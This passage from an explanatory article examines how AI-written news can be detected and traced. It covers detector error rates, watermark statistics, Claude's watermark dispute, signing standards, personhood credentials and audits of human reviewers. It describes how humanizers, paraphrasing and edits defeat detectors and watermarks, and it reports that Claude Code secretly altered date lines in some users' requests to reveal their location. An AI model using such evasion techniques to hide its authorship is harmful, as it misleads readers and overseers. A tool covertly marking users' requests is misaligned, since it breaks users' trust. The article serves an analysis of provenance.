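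After Karr and colleagues put the texts through a "humanizer", software sold for hiding AI use, the two detectors flagged 4% or fewer of the AI rewrites. Under those conditions, an author who openly had a model polish her abstract was far more likely to get flagged than one who had a model write it and then disguised the result. Other disguises can be less effective. When Saha and colleagues had a model paraphrase AI-written reviews to evade detection, Pangram still labelled 93% of them "AI" or "mixed".

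Human editing can also cause false alarms. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional academic editing. Detectors that rely on word statistics often misclassified the human-written texts as AI, and detectors' results varied with how heavily the editor had revised the text. Newspaper articles are usually edited too, though the effect may be smaller for news than for academic papers by non-native English speakers.

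How an editor treats "mixed" verdicts can matter as much as which detector they choose. In a study of university applications, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as AI use. An editor can reduce false accusations by ignoring those verdicts, but would then miss more of the texts that a person and a model wrote together.

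Some organisations already act on detector results. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected 178 papers from one of its tracks, or 18.4% of the track's submissions, after Pangram flagged large parts of them. Saha and colleagues caution against applying their 3% error rate to these papers, because the detector judges many passages in a long paper. If its mistakes are unrelated, it is very unlikely to misjudge half the passages in one paper. But an author's style could trigger the detector repeatedly, and the short reviews in the study can't be used to measure how often that happens.

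### The same verdict in different places

How far a reader can trust a detector's verdict also depends on how common machine-written text is in the source. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If a share *m* of the source's texts is machine-written, the chance that an unflagged text is human-written is 0.99(1 − *m*) / (0.99(1 − *m*) + 0.05*m*).

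The detector misses 5% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are machine-written, it misses five of them and leaves 891 human texts unflagged, so 891 of the 896 unflagged texts (99%) are human. If 900 of the 1,000 are machine-written, it misses 45 and leaves 99 human texts unflagged, so only 99 of the 144 unflagged texts (69%) are human.

| Share of texts written by machine | Chance that a flagged text is machine-written | Chance that an unflagged text is human |
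|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 69% |

At a newspaper whose reporters almost never use AI, about half of the flags would be false, so the editor should investigate before accusing anyone. On a site full of machine-written articles, a flag is nearly always right, but a clean result is only mildly reassuring. It is even less reassuring if the detector doesn't recognize the model's writing. If nine texts in ten were Muse-Glimmer rewrites and Pangram made errors at the rates Nakajima and Mizuno measured, an unflagged text would have only a 12% chance of being human-written.

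Even a perfect detector would respond only to a text's wording, which doesn't show whether anyone reviewed it. The timing of posts on Moltbook doesn't show this either. If Lind typed the false closure story herself from Monday's paper, the detector should classify it as human-written.

### A pattern hidden in the words

Detectors look for habits that models happen to have, whereas a watermark is a pattern that the model's developer adds deliberately. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out the mathematics of a well-known scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), a secret rule uses the preceding text to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list", and the model becomes somewhat more likely to choose from that list. The words seem ordinary to a reader, but anyone who knows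 the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

An unmarked text should contain green tokens only as often as chance predicts. If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary and a text of *n* tokens has *g* green ones, the test calculates

*z* = (*g* − γ*n*) / √(*n*γ(1 − γ)).

The top of the fraction is how many more green tokens the text has than expected, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count of green tokens normally varies by chance.

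Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a story has 200 tokens. About 100 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If 135 are green, *z* is 35 divided by 7.1, or about 4.9. Chance alone would produce 135 or more green tokens in fewer than one in a million texts. If the threshold is 4, the test classifies the story as watermarked. The calculation treats each token as an independent coin toss, so it can be wrong for a text that repeats phrases.

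*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) describes a stricter version in which the model may use only green tokens. That would be unworkable for news, because the model couldn't write "Tarnbridge" whenever the name wasn't on the green list. The softer rule lets the model use the right word even when it isn't on the list, but those words add nothing to the pattern. Council notices consist largely of names, dates and sums of money, so they probably have a weaker watermark than an essay of the same length.

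Short texts are a problem here too. A 40-token phone alert with the same proportion of green tokens would have 27 of them, giving a *z* of about 2.2. Unmarked text scores that high about once in 50 tries, which is far too often to justify an accusation.

Editing weakens the pattern. If Lind rewrote the second half of the 200-token story, the first half would still have about 68 green tokens, but the second would have only about 50, the number expected by chance. With a total of 118, the story would have a *z* of 2.5 and no longer pass the test. Scattered edits can each affect more than the word they change, because changing one word also changes the green list for what follows.

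*ByteMark* (2026) tested several watermarks after deleting 15% of the words or inserting a similar number of random tokens. With most methods, the edited watermarked text still scored higher than human text in more than 95% of comparisons, though it might not pass a detection threshold chosen for unedited text. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), paraphrasing a text, or translating it into Chinese and back, made the watermark harder to detect, although longer texts partly offset this. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) cites a proof that no strong watermark can survive unlimited rewriting.

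An operator can avoid watermarks by running a model that doesn't add them. A newsroom might remove one by accident if it uses one company's model to draft a story and another's to rewrite it. The first watermark may disappear, while the second model adds its own.

Someone could also put an AI watermark on a story that a reporter researched and wrote herself, by having a model rephrase the story. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested this method, which worked well for books and encyclopedia articles but poorly for code.

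### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text in all its products, including Claude Code, to comply with the EU's AI Act. Some users objected. In *No way to opt out* (Rands in Repose, 2026), the software manager Michael Lopp accepted the policy for code, since he didn't claim to have written what Claude Code produced. But he called the policy hostile to writers, saying "My writing is my work." If he asked Claude to criticise an article and pasted part of its answer into his text, that part could carry the watermark.

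The next day, Anthropic described the method in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed. When several words would do equally well, a model normally picks one at random. Claude now makes that choice using a secret key and the few words before it. Each word keeps its usual chance of appearing, but someone with the key can test whether a text's word choices match it.

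Anthropic acknowledged that the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Lopp's worry was therefore reasonable for pasted paragraphs, and for anyone whose employer or editor treats the watermark as proof of authorship. He had less reason to worry about proofreading, because correcting only grammar and punctuation might leave too few of Claude's words to detect. He didn't mind the watermark in code, which usually carries less of it because an exact command leaves the model little choice.

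Critics also disagreed with Anthropic about whether watermarking lowers the quality of text. Alexander Cui, head of research at GPTZero, told Tom's Guide (*Claude is watermarking every response*) that it does so slightly, because the model has to choose different words. Anthropic said its own tests had found no effect, and cited an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no significant difference in ratings. Cui's explanation fits green-list watermarking better than it fits Claude's method, and his company sells a competing way to detect AI text. The Gemini experiment is the best evidence of the three, though users rating answers with a thumbs-up button might not notice a small decline.

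Only Anthropic vouches for the detector's result, because nobody else has the key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, news organisations, fact-checkers and researchers, so the swimming club in Tarnbridge couldn't use it to check the pool story. The watermark now covers 19 models, including Opus 3, whose essays Anthropic publishes. With six of the older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings for how randomly the model chooses words. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* concluded that the policy was narrower than much of the press coverage suggested.

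The watermark seems to pose little privacy risk to the person who generated the text, since Anthropic says it contains nothing about the user. An earlier discovery may have made some programmers less willing to believe this claim. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* reported that since April, Claude Code had been secretly altering the date line in some users' requests to the model. A different apostrophe or date format indicated whether the user was in a Chinese time zone or connecting through certain Chinese companies. These marks were in the requests, not in Claude's output.

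### Who signed the file and who controls the account

When Claude produces an image, Anthropic attaches a signed note under an open standard called C2PA, which camera makers also use. Software computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and uses a secret key to sign it together with a statement such as "made or processed with Claude". Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has changed the picture or the statement.

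The signer vouches for the statement and a certificate confirms who the signer is, but neither guarantees that the statement is true. If Lind's signing software let her write the note, she could claim to have photographed the pool when an agent had generated the picture, and her signature would still be valid. Someone without her key can't forge her signature but can easily remove it. Anthropic warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can strip out the note. Copying text from a web page also leaves any such note behind.

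A publisher could also sign its articles, so that readers could confirm that a story came from the Tarnbridge Post and that nobody had altered it since. This would help against forged stories that use the site's name, but it wouldn't have helped Ben Touati, because the company that published articles under his name could have signed them too. How much privacy is lost depends on what the note includes. The time and place of a photograph help an editor verify it, but they could endanger a photographer working in secret.

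An agent identifier would connect an agent to its operator, as Scott Shambaugh wants. A registry would check who the operator is and give the agent a key to sign its posts. The identifier's reliability would depend heavily on how well the registry checks the operator. Moltbook required only an email address and an X account, which anyone can open under a false name.

A valid identifier wouldn't show that the agent wrote the post, because the operator or someone who stole the agent's key could use it to sign a post they wrote themselves. Operators with something to hide have no reason to register. To make them register, a platform would have to refuse unregistered agents, which requires recognising agents that claim to be people. The registry would also have to keep operators' names sealed to avoid exposing those who run harmless anonymous projects.

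A personhood credential is meant to show that an account belongs to a real person. An issuer, perhaps a government office or a bank, checks once that someone is a real person and hasn't already received a credential. She can then prove to a website that she has one. With the right cryptography, the site doesn't learn her name or which credential she used, and two sites can't combine their records to discover that she uses both.

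The issuer vouches that a credential's holder is a person, which mainly limits how many accounts she can open. If each of Brown Brothers Media's invented writers had needed a credential, the company would have had to borrow or buy about 40. People would probably sell theirs for enough money. They could also give them to AI agents, which would then post from accounts that belong to real people.

These credentials reduce privacy mainly when they are issued, because the issuer has to examine a passport or something similar, such as an eye scan. Someone who has no documents, or who is afraid of every available issuer, could lose the ability to post. That seems too great a burden for a news site to place on readers who want to comment. Requiring credentials is more reasonable for the few people who approve the site's stories, since the publisher should know their identities anyway.

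### A minimal record of the review

Karr and colleagues recommend judging authorship from drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation, and treating a detector's score as one clue at most. A publisher could keep similar evidence of its reviewers' work by extending the record that would help Lind with EU authorities. That record already includes the reviewer's name, the sources she opened, her changes and the version she approved. The publisher would add her review time and the agent's original draft, and keep the same record for drafts she rejected.

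A record of who reviewed each story can show when a site has used someone's name without that person's review. If Cleveland.com had kept such a record with personal logins, it would have contained no review by Kaitlin Durbin of the story that appeared under her name during her honeymoon.

Now suppose Lind opens the pool story at 6.10, opens the committee paper in another tab and goes to make coffee. At 6.14 she comes back, changes "nine months" to "three-quarters of a year" and approves the story without having read either document. Her record accurately shows a named reviewer, four minutes, one change and the right source.

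| Entry | What it can expose | How a careless reviewer can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A name attached without any review | Lend her login to a colleague or an agent |
| Version | Changes made after approval | Approve that version unread |
| Time | Approval too quick for anyone to have read it | Leave the page open and do something else |
| Changes | Factual errors left untouched | Replace a word with a synonym |
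| Sources opened | A review of the draft alone | Open the committee paper and ignore it |

A good reviewer can look worse in the record if he works quickly. The clerk might reject the same draft in twenty seconds because he knows this committee can't close anything without a vote of the full council. If the publisher rewarded long reviews, he would learn to leave the page open too. The record is therefore more useful for detecting missing reviews than for identifying good ones.

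### What an outside audit can add

An auditor who read only the records would count Lind's coffee break as a review, so he also has to examine some of the stories. The site should first publish a fingerprint of the day's records each evening, which would reveal any later changes to them. The auditor would then choose stories at random, without warning, and include rejected drafts.

For each one, he would check the facts in both the agent's draft and the version Lind approved, ringing the town hall if necessary. Comparing the two would show what her review achieved. Suppose 12 of 100 drafts had a serious error. Lind is probably a useful reviewer if she corrected or rejected nine of the 12, but not if she stopped only one, however long she kept the pages open. Unlike planting errors, this test uses mistakes the agents actually make, and nobody has to put a false statement into a draft.

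With only 12 errors, the audit gives a rough result. A reviewer who stops nine could have a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%, and a reviewer who stops one could have a rate of up to about 39%. The audit can therefore separate a good reviewer from a very bad one, but it can't rank two decent ones. Checking 100 stories at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, which a small site might manage once a year.

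The audit works less well if the agents rarely make mistakes. If only one of the 100 drafts had an error, Lind could miss it despite reading carefully or stop it by luck, and the auditor would learn almost nothing about how carefully she reviews. He would then need planted errors. He could also question her on the day of the review. If she had read the committee paper, she should remember that it only recommended the closure. Someone who reviews sixty stories a day will forget many details, so he should ask about a story's main claim rather than details like the cost of the roof.

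A careless reviewer could still pass an audit by working properly only when she expects one, or by having a friend conduct it. The publisher normally pays the auditor, who may worry about losing the contract if he reports too many errors. If he published his method and the number of errors he found, someone else could at least repeat the audit.

The records also need protection, because they log a reviewer's working day minute by minute, and a list of her phone calls could expose a confidential source. Only the auditor should see that level of detail, under a duty of confidence. Readers need much less detail. If the pool story carried a line such as "Checked against the committee paper; town hall not contacted", the swimming club would know which question to ask.
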